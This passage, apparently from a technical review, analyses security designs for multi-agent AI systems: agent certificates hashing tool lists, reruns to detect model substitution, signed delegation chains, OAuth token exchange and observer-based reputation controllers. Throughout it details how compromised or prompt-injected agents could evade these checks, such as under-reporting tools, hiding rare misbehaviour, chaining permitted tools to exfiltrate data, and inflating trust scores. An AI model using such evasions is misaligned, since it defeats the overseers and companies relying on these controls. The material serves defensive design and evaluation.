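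Zhou arranges everyone who issues or holds a certificate in a tree. The root CA is at the top, with organisations, people and agents below it, and each issuer is directly above the parties it certified. An agent may certify only other agents. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could vouch for a person, who could then approve things that agents may not. Each certificate also sets limits that the certificates below it cannot exceed.

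The passwords and keys that agents ask for have risk tiers from T0 to T3. T0 is the most sensitive and is for people only. A verifier refuses a secret whose tier is above the agent's limit. "Above" has to mean more sensitive here, because lower numbers mark more sensitive secrets. A check that refused only higher numbers would allow an agent limited to T2 to get a T1 secret.

The attacker in this model has five powers:

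- reading, changing and blocking network traffic
- taking over a limited number of agents
- creating new agents with their own keys
- changing an agent's tools without changing its certificate
- inventing or altering entries in the record of interactions

Zhou assumes the attacker cannot forge signatures, find two inputs with the same hash, or take over a CA, a person or an organisation. The last assumption excludes break-ins like the one at DigiNotar, for which Zhou relies on the usual remedies, such as public logs and short certificate lifetimes.

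### The tool list in the certificate

Besides the usual name, key, dates and signature, the certificate names the agent's model and version, its limits, and whether its answers are repeatable enough to check later. It also covers a list with each tool's name, version, permissions and hash. The software puts the list in a standard order and hashes it:

certified hash = SHA-256(tool list when the issuer signed)

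running hash = SHA-256(tool list now)

When an agent asks for a secret, the verifier makes four checks.

1. The certificate chain starts at a trusted root, every signature is valid, and no certificate exceeds its issuer's limits.
2. The running hash equals the certified hash.
3. The secret's tier is within the agent's limit.
4. Nobody has revoked the certificate.

The published procedure doesn't check the certificate's dates or require the agent to prove that it holds the private key. A working verifier would need both checks, which mutual TLS could provide.

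### A research agent that gains a payment tool

Suppose the company certifies the research agent for a search tool only, and someone later adds a payment tool.

| | When certified | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Name and public key | research, K | research, K |
| Issuer's signature | valid | valid |
| Tools | search | search, payment |
| Certified hash | A | A |
| Running hash | A | B |

The agent then asks for the password to the invoice archive, which it needs for its normal work. The verifier guarding the password computes B, finds A in the certificate and refuses the request. An ordinary certificate check would have accepted it, because everything else is unchanged. To restore access, someone has to remove the payment tool or get the issuer to sign a new certificate containing B.

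The refusal only blocks access that goes through the verifier. If the payment tool had a saved company card and the agent could call the tool directly, the agent could pay without asking for any secret. Zhou's design therefore puts the verifier in a proxy, a program that the agent's tool calls pass through. The company would also have to block every other route to the tools.

### Who reports the tool list

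Zhou's procedure takes the agent's current tool list as an input and has no step to confirm it. An attacker who has taken over the research agent could leave the payment tool off the list, and the verifier would compute A and grant access. Nguyen and Husain's system had the same weakness, since a compromised computer could falsely report the approved model.

Zhou's proof does not cover this case. It shows that two different tool lists will practically never have the same hash, so a changed list fails the check, but only if the verifier hashes the agent's real list. That is hard to guarantee when the attacker may control the agent.

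A version for use between companies depends even more on the agent, because the agent computes the running hash itself. A company may not want a supplier to see all its tools, so Zhou uses BBS+ signatures, which let an agent prove some facts about its certificate and hide the rest. Checking such a proof takes about 14 milliseconds, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for the basic version.

A proxy could avoid the problem by comparing each tool call with the certified list instead of asking the agent what tools it has. If the research agent called the payment tool, the proxy would detect the call and could block it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes another option, in which the software that runs the agent checks signed lists of permissions as it loads each skill, before it reads any outside text, so a hostile web page could not interfere with the check.

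*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a design in which the tool list matters less. Adding a tool does not give an agent access to existing files, commands or services, because the surrounding software checks each use of them separately. An agent given the payment tool still could not make payments without permission to reach the bank account. This is probably the stronger protection inside one company, but a supplier would still have to take the company's word that it uses such software.

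Even an accurate tool list may reveal little. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) found signs that half of the listed skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents, could run shell commands. The standard format lets authors list a skill's tools but does not require them to list everything it can do. An agent certified to run shell commands could download and start a payment program without changing its tool list. Zhou acknowledges that certifying such a tool does not predict how it will be used, and recommends confining it or monitoring it as it runs.

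### Running the model again

An agent could keep its certified tools and secretly use a different model. To detect this, Zhou has a checker run the declared model again on the recorded input, with the same settings, and compare the answers:

match = number of positions with the same character / length of the longer answer

An extra word near the start shifts everything after it, so two answers with the same meaning can score very low. In tests of nine models, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 on average against its own earlier answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.617 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Answers from different models scored 0.114 against each other. Zhou describes 100 prompts with ten repetitions for each model, which would give 9,000 answers across the nine models, but reports 5,400, so it is unclear what the averages cover.

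The check is much weaker for models that rarely repeat themselves. At the best threshold Zhou found, 0.146, the share of honest answers that fail and the share of substitutes that pass add up to about 43%. If only 2% of substitutes pass, as Zhou estimates, about 41% of honest answers fail. Zhou argues that a substitute would almost never pass ten checks in a row, but an honest agent with a 59% chance of passing each check would also pass all ten only about 0.5% of the time. An honest agent running a model as repeatable as Haiku 4.5 would pass all ten far more often.

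Zhou also trained hidden harmful behaviours into three small open models. The check detected the altered models in about 99% of cases on average and never in fewer than 90%. They were easy to catch because they gave different answers even to harmless prompts, so a more careful attacker might avoid detection by changing less.

Zhou derives a limit on what such an attacker could hide. If a substitute passes n checks on randomly chosen prompts, then with 99% confidence the share of prompts on which it would fail is at most:

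1 − 0.01^(1/n)

For 200 checks, this is 2.3%. A payments agent could do serious damage within that limit. A substitute that misbehaved on one request in 1,000 would pass all 200 checks about 82% of the time.

Rerunning the model does not reveal prompt injection either. If the research agent reads a page that contains a demand for a false deposit, its certified model may well give the same report when rerun on that page, because the right model ran both times. Zhou points out a related limit for chains of agents. If nobody can check the research agent, rerunning the planning agent shows only that its model handled the report as expected.

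### A signed record of each exchange

Each entry in Zhou's record names the sender and receiver and contains hashes of their certificates, the input, the output and the previous entry. Both agents sign each entry, so the payments agent cannot later invent a request from the planning agent, whereas it could do so in its own record of a TLS session. The entries leave out the text of the input and output, which the agents' owners disclose only if there is an investigation.

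Zhou claims that nobody can change, delete or reorder entries without detection but, as with Nguyen and Husain's log, this does not hold for the latest entries. Zhou also assumes that the company running the record will not leave anything out. Two compromised agents could also agree on a false entry. The record does not stop prompt injection, but it can help investigators find where the hostile text entered.

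### Seven attacks on a working system

Zhou tested the design on a research assistant made up of five agents, using real calls to Claude models. In 90 runs without an attack, the checks raised no false alarms over 630 tool calls. They detected all seven attacks.

| Attack | How the system detected it |
|---|---|
| Agent gains a tool | Tool is not on the certified list |
| Agent uses another model | Model differs from the certificate |
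| Agent delegates without authority | No valid certificate chain |
| Someone alters the record | Hashes no longer link up |
| Someone replaces a tool's code | Tool-list hash differs |
| Delegation goes too many levels deep | Certificate's limit exceeded |
| Agent sends attacker's text as its answer | Rerun gives a different answer |

Three alternatives, including OAuth and ordinary activity logging, detected none of the attacks. That comparison is not very informative, because Zhou chose attacks that match the new checks. Nine further attack scenarios were short automated tests of the code, which confirm that the rules work as written but not that an attacker couldn't get around them.

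The last attack in the table was easy to detect because the two answers had nothing in common. Zhou set the threshold for that test at 0.85. In the earlier experiment, the agent's declared model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged only 0.823 when its answers were compared with each other, so an answer from the declared model with an average score would also have failed.

The checks added about 10 milliseconds to a run of roughly 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%. They can't have included running a model again, which takes seconds. Zhou also argues that fully checking an agent with unrestricted tools takes at least as much computing as the original work, so the low overhead applies only to the certificates and the record.

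### New behaviour under an old description

*ETDI* (2025), an earlier proposal for signing tool definitions, gives the example of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0". After users approve it, its provider changes it to search their documents for financial files and upload them, but keeps the name and version number. Zhou's certificate would expose this change if the issuer had hashed the tool's source code and the verifier could inspect the code now running. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the name, version and description of how to call the tool, so the hash would stay the same.

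Rerunning the agent probably would not reveal such a change, although Zhou suggests it would. If the checker uses the tool's recorded output, the model receives the same text and gives the same answer. If the checker calls the altered tool again, the tool will probably behave in the same altered way. The answers would differ if the tool had changed between the two runs, but an unaltered price search would also give different results on different days. If the altered tool secretly uploads data, the answer might not change at all.

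Tools do change in this way, usually for innocent reasons. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven gave different responses even though their recorded versions had not changed. Three were weather tools with new content, and three changed after reinstallation because they used a newer version of another software package. A hash of a tool's own code would miss a change in another package unless it also covered every package the tool depends on.

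Chen and colleagues propose storing a tool's trusted answers to test requests and checking its new answers against them. In an experiment with altered tools, an agent received wrong values in 15 of 16 tasks without this check and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the changed behaviour. The benchmark scored every task as a success in both cases, so the score alone would not have revealed the wrong values.

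The verifier may also check a different version of a tool from the one the agent uses. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) shows that when a request to GitHub's MCP server to create a repository has no privacy setting, version 1.4 makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. An agent might prepare the request for 1.4, but the request might reach a server still running 1.3. Checking the tool list beforehand would not prevent this unless the server that carries out the request also confirms its version.

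### Permitted tools that are dangerous together

Suppose the research agent's certificate lists one tool for reading invoices and another for sending email. A hostile page contains an instruction to send the invoices to an outsider. Both tools are on the list and work as described, so the hashes match and the certificate passes verification. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes attacks of this kind, in which each tool is legitimate and the harm comes from using them in sequence.

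Zhou proves that two agents cannot combine their certificates to get a secret that neither could get alone. The agents can still combine what each is allowed to do. For example, one can read the invoices and pass them to another that sends email. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) suggests rules that cover the whole task, such as allowing an agent to read sensitive data or publish, but not both.

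Zhu and Wang also show that an agent can gain new powers through a tool it already has. For example, an agent allowed to rent a cloud computer might receive one that comes with administrator access. The rental doesn't change the agent's tool list, and its price may be within budget. In their design, software checks what each newly acquired resource can do before releasing it to the agent. In a small test, the design let both harmless requests through, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorised program.

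### How often the tool list changes

Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking under 0.1 milliseconds. The computing time is trivial, but Zhou also requires a person or organisation to approve every change. Someone would have to review ten updates a week, and the agent would have no access until they did. Automatic renewal is safe while the list of tools stays the same, but automatically signing a changed list would bypass the required approval.

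Real tools probably change less often than that. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official list of MCP servers for 89 days and found that a median of 1.47% of entries changed each day. At that rate, ten entries would together change about 54 times a year, or roughly once a week. But three-quarters of the servers never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes, so a company could avoid much of the work by choosing stable tools. Bharti tracked the servers' public entries, not the tools themselves, so the true number of changes could be higher.

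To reduce the number of new certificates, Zhou suggests approving a range of versions, such as any version 2 of a search tool. This would also let risky changes through. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 8,900 MCP servers with more than one published version and found that 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the agent's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The certificate would need to include the host's address and require new approval when that address changes.

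Zou and colleagues avoid reissuing the whole certificate by giving each tool its own signed credential, tied to the agent's identity. The agent can add a tool if the permissions that tool needs are within the maximum on the agent's identity card. Adding a currency converter would take one new credential. But if the company had set the research agent's maximum permissions too broadly and included payments, the agent could gain a payment tool without anyone at the company approving it.

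## Signed delegation and signed outputs

A certificate describes an agent before it acts, even when it lists the agent's tools. If the payments agent sends money to the wrong account, the company also needs evidence of what each agent sent and who authorized it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes two layers of evidence. One shows which organisation released an output, and the other shows the chain of agents through which the task was delegated.

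This evidence matters most when different organisations run the agents. Suppose an outside payment firm now runs the payments agent, while the company still runs the planning agent. Liu and Yu call both organisations deployers, because each hosts an agent and controls its signing key.

### A signature over the released output

When the planning agent finishes a transfer request, the software that runs it, called the runtime, hashes the request's exact bytes and signs a record containing the hash. The language model never has the signing key and cannot fill in the record. The record also contains the agent's identifier, the deployer's name, the creation and expiry times, and a nonce, which is a random number used only once. Two more fields identify the parent (the agent that delegated the task) and the record's position in the chain.

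The receiver looks up the deployer's public key in its own registry and checks that nobody has revoked it. It then verifies the signature and the dates, hashes the bytes it received and compares the result with the hash in the record.

The design depends on four components:

- The runtime must sign the bytes that the agent really released.
- The signing key must stay secret.
- The registry must admit only approved deployers, or an attacker could simply register.
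- The verifier, the software that checks the records, must make every check.

Everything else may be hostile, including the language models, their tools and the network.

### From the employee to the payments agent

Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so the records form a chain. For a licence renewal, the chain might look like this:

| | Employee's grant | Planning agent's record | Payments agent's record |
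|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Employee | Company's runtime | Payment firm's runtime |
| Parent | None | Hash of employee's grant | Hash of planning agent's record |
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Permissions | read:prices, pay:licences, pay:travel | read:prices, pay:licences | pay:licences |
| Output | Hash of the instruction | Hash of the transfer request | Hash of the payment confirmation |
| Expires | 18:00 | 12:00 | 10:15 |
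| Nonce | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ |

Two parts of this table go beyond Liu and Yu's design. Only deployers issue records in their system, so the employee would need a signing key or the company would have to sign on the employee's behalf. Their software also does not compare permissions.

The permissions follow a rule from Trujillo (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The draft calls each permission a scope. An agent may hold only scopes that its parent also holds. Extended to the employee, the rule is:

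scopes(payments agent) ⊆ scopes(planning agent) ⊆ scopes(employee)

The symbol ⊆ means everything in the list on the left is also in the list on the right, and the two lists may be equal. A request for no scopes would satisfy the rule automatically, so Trujillo requires software to refuse such a request.

The software compares scopes letter by letter and does not interpret them. It therefore does not treat "pay-up-to-3000" as part of "pay-up-to-5000", and the planning agent could pass on the lower limit only if its own list contained both. The company would do better to enforce spending limits separately.

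The rule also means the planning agent must have the scope "pay:licences" to pass it on, although until now only the payments agent could use the bank account. A coordinating agent would hold the permissions of every agent below it, which would make it a valuable target. The draft seems to offer a way around this. A separate signed policy can grant an agent less than its certificate allows, while a new agent's scopes are checked against its parent's certificate. The planning agent could then pass on a permission it cannot use itself, as long as the payment service also checks the policy.

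### Five attacks on the chain

The two designs cover different attacks:

| Attack | Liu and Yu | Trujillo |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nonce | Nonce and 60-second limit |
| Substituted output | Hash of the output | Not covered |
| Inserted agent | Hash of the parent's record | Parent named in the certificate |
| Widened grant | Not covered | Subset rule |
| Too many sub-agents | Signed limit and a counter | Counter at the registry |

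In a replay attack, someone copies a transfer request and its record, then sends both again to get a second payment. Every signature would still verify. Liu and Yu's verifier can reject the copy if its operator has given it permanent storage for the nonces (single-use values) it has seen. But verifiers do not share their lists of nonces, so each of the payment firm's servers could accept the same record once.

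In Trujillo's draft, the registry rejects a request to start an agent if the request's timestamp is more than 60 seconds ahead of or behind the registry's clock. The registry must store each nonce for at least two minutes, because a request stamped 60 seconds ahead of its clock stays acceptable for 120 seconds. It also stores the nonces of requests it rejects. Otherwise, an attacker could resend a rejected request until circumstances changed and the registry accepted it.

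**Substituted output.** If someone changes the account number in the transfer request on its way to the payment firm, the hash no longer matches. The check cannot detect a change made before the runtime signs, for example by an attacker who controls the runtime.

Suppose an attacker inserts an invented approval agent between the planning and payments agents to make a transfer look reviewed. The hash in the payments agent's record exposes the insertion because it matches the planning agent's record, not the invented one, and the attacker cannot change that hash without the payment firm's key. The hash also exposes the removal of a real agent from the middle of a chain. Signatures alone would not reveal the removal, because the remaining ones would still verify.

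The position numbers reveal records missing from the start of the chain, but not a missing last record, because the remaining records form a valid chain that ends one agent earlier.

Suppose the payments agent's record also lists "pay:bonuses", a scope the planning agent does not have. Liu and Yu's verifier would accept the record if the signatures were valid. Under Trujillo's rule, the registry would refuse to issue a certificate with that scope.

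A manipulated planning agent could start hundreds of real sub-agents, each with a correct record. Signatures alone do not prevent this, so Liu and Yu also require a signed limit and a counter for each parent. Even a limit of three sub-agents per parent would allow 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 sub-agents over three levels.

In the draft, the registry keeps the count and must check the limit and record the new agent in one step, as Louck's PCAT does with payments. The draft also limits the total, because the company must register every agent individually and only one copy of each may run at a time. This would burden a company that runs thousands of copies a day, since each simultaneous copy would need its own registration with two signatures.

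### When a thief has one signing key

Liu and Yu's main result concerns a thief who has one deployer's key. They compare three ways of linking two agents' records. In the simplest, only the payment firm signs the link. Another also needs only the firm's signature but combines all the records into a single hash, much as a certificate log does. In the third, both deployers sign:

company and payment firm each sign: (purpose label, SHA-256(planning agent's record), payments agent's record)

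Suppose a thief steals the payment firm's key and invents a record in which the company's planning agent ordered a transfer. If the verifier requires only the firm's signature, the thief needs just the stolen key and a copy of any record from the planning agent. A verifier that also requires the company's signature rejects the invented record, because the company never signed it.

| Stolen key | What the thief tries | One signature | Both signatures |
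|---|---|---|---|
| Payment firm's | Invent an order from the company | Accepted | Rejected |
| Company's | Rewrite an old record that the payment firm's record refers to | Rejected | Rejected |
| Either | Rewrite that deployer's own latest records | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both | Invent an order | Accepted | Accepted |

The result follows almost directly from the design, since the thief lacks a signature that the verifier requires. Liu and Yu prove that the thief could succeed only by forging that signature or breaking the hash function, and don't claim to have invented new cryptography.

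The second signature protects the company from false blame, but theft of the company's own key would probably be more dangerous. The thief could sign a new transfer request as the company, and an honest payment firm would have no reason to refuse it. The study's test of a stolen parent key covers only rewriting old records.

The company also cannot sign until the payments agent has produced its output, because the signature covers the output's hash. In Liu and Yu's live test, the second agent had already called its tool and written its answer by then. A payments agent that worked in the same order would have sent the money before the company signed or refused. The signature therefore works as evidence after an incident, as Liu and Yu intend. Preventing a payment would also require a signed permission before the payments agent acts.

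### Test results and admitted gaps

Liu and Yu altered chains in 27,000 trials, and their software rejected every one. It checked only the links in 15,000 trials and the complete records in the other 12,000. Liu and Yu specified the kinds of alteration in advance, so they rightly treat this as a test of their code and not as a measure of security.

The live test used two agents and a tool server, running as separate programs on one computer. The first agent delegated to the second over A2A, and the second called a tool over MCP and wrote its answer with the language model Llama 3.1. The test included 30 tasks with each kind of evidence and an attempt to pass off a false claim made with only the second agent's key.

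| Evidence | Mean time per task | Size of evidence | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770.8 ms | 0 bytes | Nothing to check |
| One signature on the link | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Both signatures on the link | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

All the genuine chains passed. Tasks with two signatures involve more work than tasks with one, but took less time on average. Some of the difference must therefore come from variation in the rest of the task. Creating and checking the two-signature evidence took about 28 milliseconds, compared with 681 for the model's answer.

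In another test, Liu and Yu put the two signers and a coordinator on Amazon servers in three zones. All 1,000 genuine chains passed. Creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.0, excluding TLS and a key-management service. The software rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key, and it issued no record when the parent refused to sign. Liu and Yu ran both sides themselves, so they did not test how two independent companies would manage their keys and registries.

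One acknowledged limitation is that the software does not check the order of outputs within a session. Suppose the planning agent sends "pay the invoice" and then "cancel that payment", and someone on the network swaps the two messages. Both are genuine and new to the receiver, so both pass. Their creation times differ, but the software does not compare them. It does not number the outputs either, so a missing message would leave no visible gap. A record can be labelled as covering one turn, one tool call or a whole session, but the software does not enforce the label.

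The design also doesn't specify how deployers would replace old keys and tell every verifier about revoked ones. The company's signer has to be online, or the delegation fails. Liu and Yu earlier used language models to look for attacks, but they don't count those results as evidence for the current version, partly because the prompts are missing.

### OAuth tokens that name the user and the agent

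OAuth offers a more established way to record delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program trades one token for another at an authorization server. The payments agent could present a token that represents the employee and receive one to use at the bank.

The server can issue the new token in two forms. In one, which the standard calls impersonation, the bank cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. In this case the impersonation is authorized, but the bank's records would not show that an agent was involved. In the other form, delegation, the token names both:

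subject: employee

current actor: payments agent

earlier actor: planning agent

The bank may use the employee's identity and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a payment. The standard makes earlier actors "informational only", so the bank must not use the planning agent's involvement as a reason to refuse the payment. The employee's token can also name an agent that may act for the employee, and the server can check this before issuing the new token.

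The employee and the planning agent do not sign their own steps in this history, so the bank has to rely on the authorization server to record them accurately. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unreviewed write-up from February 2026, argues that a compromised agent could therefore obtain a properly signed token with a false history. In the draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) also note that the standard lacks common rules for preserving and checking the chain, and propose six ways to add them. In another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) similarly finds no consistent way to describe delegated actors across different kinds of token.

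RFC 8693 does not contain the subset rule that Trujillo attributes to it. It only suggests using scopes and short token lifetimes to limit abuse. An exchange also doesn't create a lasting link between the two tokens, so cancelling the employee's token does not necessarily cancel the one the payments agent received.

Token exchange is probably the simpler choice inside one company, where every agent can trust the same authorization server. Between the company and the payment firm, separate signatures help because neither has to rely on the other's server as the only evidence.

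### The IETF draft and its versions

Trujillo's draft is an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF. Trujillo published the first version in May. The latest, version 03, is dated 4 September 2026 and expires on 8 March 2027.

The draft combines X.509 certificates, the standard kind used in TLS, with the subset rule. A company's registry issues every agent's certificate, and agents may not issue certificates themselves. When the planning agent wants to start another agent, the registry makes these checks:

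1. The planning agent's certificate allows it to start agents and names this one.
2. The new agent is registered, and nobody has revoked or disabled it.
3. The policy currently in force for the planning agent also allows it to start this agent.
4. The requested scopes are a subset of the planning agent's.
5. The planning agent has not reached its limit on sub-agents, and no other copy of the new agent has a valid certificate.

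The registry then issues a certificate that names the planning agent as the parent. In Trujillo's August version, the parent's name appeared only in an unsigned document beside the certificate, so a new agent could have claimed the parent with the widest permissions. An earlier version did not require the signature on a policy to cover the policy's version number, so anyone could have raised the number on an old policy and presented it as current. Similarly, in Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the holder of an expired certificate could change its date.

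Trujillo found these faults by writing software from the text and attacking it. This is a good way to improve a draft but weak evidence that the design is ready for use. Trujillo maintains all three known implementations, and only one follows the current version. According to the draft, an implementation by an unrelated developer would be more informative than all three.

According to the draft, ordinary certificate checks do not compare scopes. A new agent's certificate could be correctly signed and still list permissions that its parent lacks, so each developer has to write a separate check that the new agent's permissions are a subset of its parent's. Version 03 reduces the danger by marking the scope information as critical, which means software must reject the certificate if it does not recognise that information. Ordinary mutual TLS software would therefore refuse these certificates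 until someone adapted it.

### What the records add to mutual TLS

A transfer request signed by the company can convince an auditor long after the connection has closed, unlike the payments agent's own record of a TLS session. The company and the firm would still need TLS to keep the request private. They would also have to store the text of each message, because the record contains only its hash.

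The records would not stop the false deposit in the purchasing example, because every agent's output would have a valid signature. The company's server would probably sign the link to the payments agent too, because the company's own planning agent made the request. The subset rule would not help if the deposit counted as part of paying for a licence.

Afterwards, investigators could use the stored messages to find the report where the deposit first appeared. They would also need a copy of the web page, because Liu and Yu's records cover what an agent released but not what it read. Zhou's record includes a hash of the input, which would let investigators confirm they had the right page.

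Even then, the signatures would not show why the planning agent asked for the money. It might have followed the false report, misread an old invoice or acted on a real instruction from the employee. The request could be identical in each case. The company could have the planning agent explain every request, but the runtime's signature would prove only that the agent gave that explanation, not that it was the real reason.

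## Authenticated agents that report falsely

A company that checks every signature still has to decide how much of each signed message to believe. A properly signed report confirming a supplier's account number could still be false because the sender lied, made a mistake or believed a hostile web page.

In *Trust, Accountability and Control*, an article in the journal *Information*, Furno and Loia (2026) study a design that has this problem. One agent proposes an action, an authorised observer assesses it, and a controller decides whether to allow it. The controller considers both the proposing agent's permissions and its recorded behaviour, so it can refuse a permitted agent that has a bad record.

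The experiments cover both the unauthorised effects that the controller prevents and the legitimate operations that it blocks. The second matters because a controller that refused every operation would prevent all unauthorised payments but be useless. The design fails in two important cases, when authorised observers submit dishonest assessments and when privileged operations bypass the controller.

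### How a false report changes a decision

A behavioural record can be a single score between 0 and 1 that moves with each report. A common way to update such a score is a weighted average:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × assessment

Here the assessment is 1 for good conduct and 0 for bad, and λ determines how much the past counts. For example, the simulation in *PQ-FundusChain*, a design for sharing images of the retina, used a memory factor of 0.8 and an initial score of 0.60. The threshold for access was 0.70, and users whose score fell below 0.50 lost their access rights.

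The weighted average with these settings shows what a false report could do in the purchasing example, though the resulting figures are not Furno and Loia's. Suppose the planning agent has one good report so far, which gives it a score of 0.68. It has read the false demand for a deposit and proposes a transfer of 4,000 euros, which is within its permissions. An observer agent checks the account number against the supplier's records and finds that they do not match.

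| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 0 | 1 |
| Observer's signature | Valid | Valid |
| New score | 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.544 | 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 = 0.744 |
| Controller's decision | Refuse | Pay |

The controller followed its rule correctly in both columns. The false report also stays in the record, so the planning agent starts its next request with a better score than it should.

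An observer can also harm an honest agent by falsely reporting bad conduct. If the agent has a score of 0.80, one false report lowers it to 0.64 and blocks the agent's next legitimate payment. Three in a row lower it to 0.41, and the agent loses all its access rights.

The score is unsafe even when observers are honest. An attacker could use harmless price checks to earn six good reports, which would raise a new agent's score to about 0.90. A bad report would then lower it only to 0.72, so the controller would still pay the false deposit despite the observer's correct objection. In the *PQ-FundusChain* simulation, a malicious user similarly gained trust at first and lost access only after sustained bad behaviour, which would be too late to stop a single large payment. It would be safer for an objection to block the disputed payment whatever the agent's score, and for the score to affect only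 later requests.

### Counting each report once

Furno and Loia's design guards against counting one report twice. With the same numbers, an agent that starts at 0.60 has a score of 0.68 after one good report, which is not enough for access. If the controller counted that report again, the score would rise to 0.744 and the agent would get access without doing anything more.

A nonce in each signed report, as in Liu and Yu's design, would reveal a copied report, but not a second report that a dishonest observer writes about the same transfer with a new nonce. To reject the second report, the controller also has to identify the transfer and accept only one assessment of it from each observer.

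Even this rule can fail if the agents choose how to divide their work. A planning agent that split one price check into ten could collect ten good reports for the same task. The controller would have to count the task once, or give small, harmless actions very little weight.

### What post-quantum signatures protect

Furno and Loia use post-quantum signatures, which are meant to remain secure against quantum computers. A signature such as Schnorr's is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. An attacker with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work it out, and could then sign false reports as any observer whose public key they had. Post-quantum schemes rely on different mathematical problems, for which no efficient quantum method is known.

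Behavioural records may need this protection sooner than a short conversation does, because an auditor might check them years later. NIST plans to deprecate the older, vulnerable algorithms from 2030 and disallow them after 2035.

The change of algorithm prevents an outsider from forging an observer's report, but a false report signed by the observer itself, like the one in the table above, would have the same effect on the controller with either kind of signature.

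### When several observers make the same mistake

One way to guard against a bad observer is to ask several and follow the majority. How well this works depends on whether the observers make their mistakes independently. The table shows how often the majority would be wrong under three assumptions if each observer were wrong about one payment in ten.

| | One observer | Three observers | Nine observers |
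|---|---|---|---|
| All mistakes independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| A shared fault misleads everyone in 5% of cases | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Observers always make the same mistakes | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, adding observers removes most of the independent mistakes, but the majority is still wrong at least 5% of the time. The company would pay for nine observers but get little more protection than it got from three.

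Like Doug and Mira, observers that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistake. Using different models helps only if they fail on different inputs. Louck's poisoned listing fooled models from three companies (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large) almost every time, so a panel of those three would have approved the payment.

Different models can also make the same mistake if they use the same source. If three observers look up the supplier's account number on the same altered web page, all three will confirm the attacker's number. The number of separate sources matters more here than the number of signatures, so one observer should instead use last year's invoice, and another should use a contact the company had before the request arrived.

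Information can also degrade as it passes between agents, and errors can compound, as Jennifer Tang warns in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*. If the research agent miscopies one digit of an account number and sends the number to three observers, their agreement doesn't show that it matches the original invoice, so each observer needs to read the invoice itself.

Observers should also sign their assessments before they see anyone else's, because later observers may otherwise follow the first. Models in the study by Gong and colleagues similarly gave up correct answers after reading another agent's wrong one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its August 2026 account of the Hugging Face incident that genuine agents treated their peers' conduct as a reason to continue.

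A majority vote protects less well against deliberate lies than against occasional mistakes. If one of the three observers always approves the attacker's payments, the majority approves a bad payment whenever either of the other two approves it by mistake. If those two each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, the panel approves 19% of bad payments, compared with 10% for one honest observer alone.

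Requiring all three to approve would reduce that figure to 1%, because both honest observers would have to be wrong. But it would also let the dishonest observer block every payment. Even if all three were honest and each wrongly rejected one legitimate payment in ten, they would block about 27% of legitimate payments, compared with 2.8% under majority rule. A company might accept this for rare, large transfers, with an employee to settle disagreements, but it would be a poor rule for routine purchases.

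Microsoft is developing observers of this kind. Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security and safety implications* reports that Microsoft's "Guardian Agents" are meant to check every agent's actions before they happen. It also quotes Hayete Gallot, a Microsoft security executive, as writing that frontier models, "regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted". If so, a guardian that relies on such a model needs checking too, and a second guardian using the same model would not solve the problem.

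### Evidence that the controller can check

The controller would depend less on its observers if they sent evidence instead of a verdict. In the purchasing example, an observer could attach a statement, signed by the supplier, that gives the account number. CoralOS would need the same kind of statement for wallet addresses. A dishonest observer could withhold the statement, but it could not get a different account number accepted.

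Sharif writes in an individual draft submitted to the IETF that protocols designed for human-operated software cannot be used to determine which agent acted, whether it was authorised, or whether the evidence of its action is independently verifiable.

*Toward cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes evidence that a particular request from a particular agent satisfies the policy that applies to it at that moment. The work is an early hypothesis with a proof of concept. Such evidence suits conditions software can decide exactly, such as whether 4,000 euros is below the limit or whether the supplier is on an approved list. The controller would not have to rely on an observer's report for either condition.

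Such evidence is much less useful for facts outside the computer. No calculation can establish that a supplier delivered a licence or that a deposit is necessary. An observer can attach a delivery note, but then the controller relies on whoever wrote the note. If a fraudulent supplier signed it, the check would succeed even though the statement was false.

An observer can also mislead with genuine evidence by leaving some of it out. It could send the supplier's signed account number from last year and omit a later notice that the supplier had closed the account. An expiry date would help, as would a rule that the controller fetches the latest statement itself. But if the controller requires many documents before it pays, it will also refuse some honest requests because a document is missing.

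### Limits on what a report can unlock

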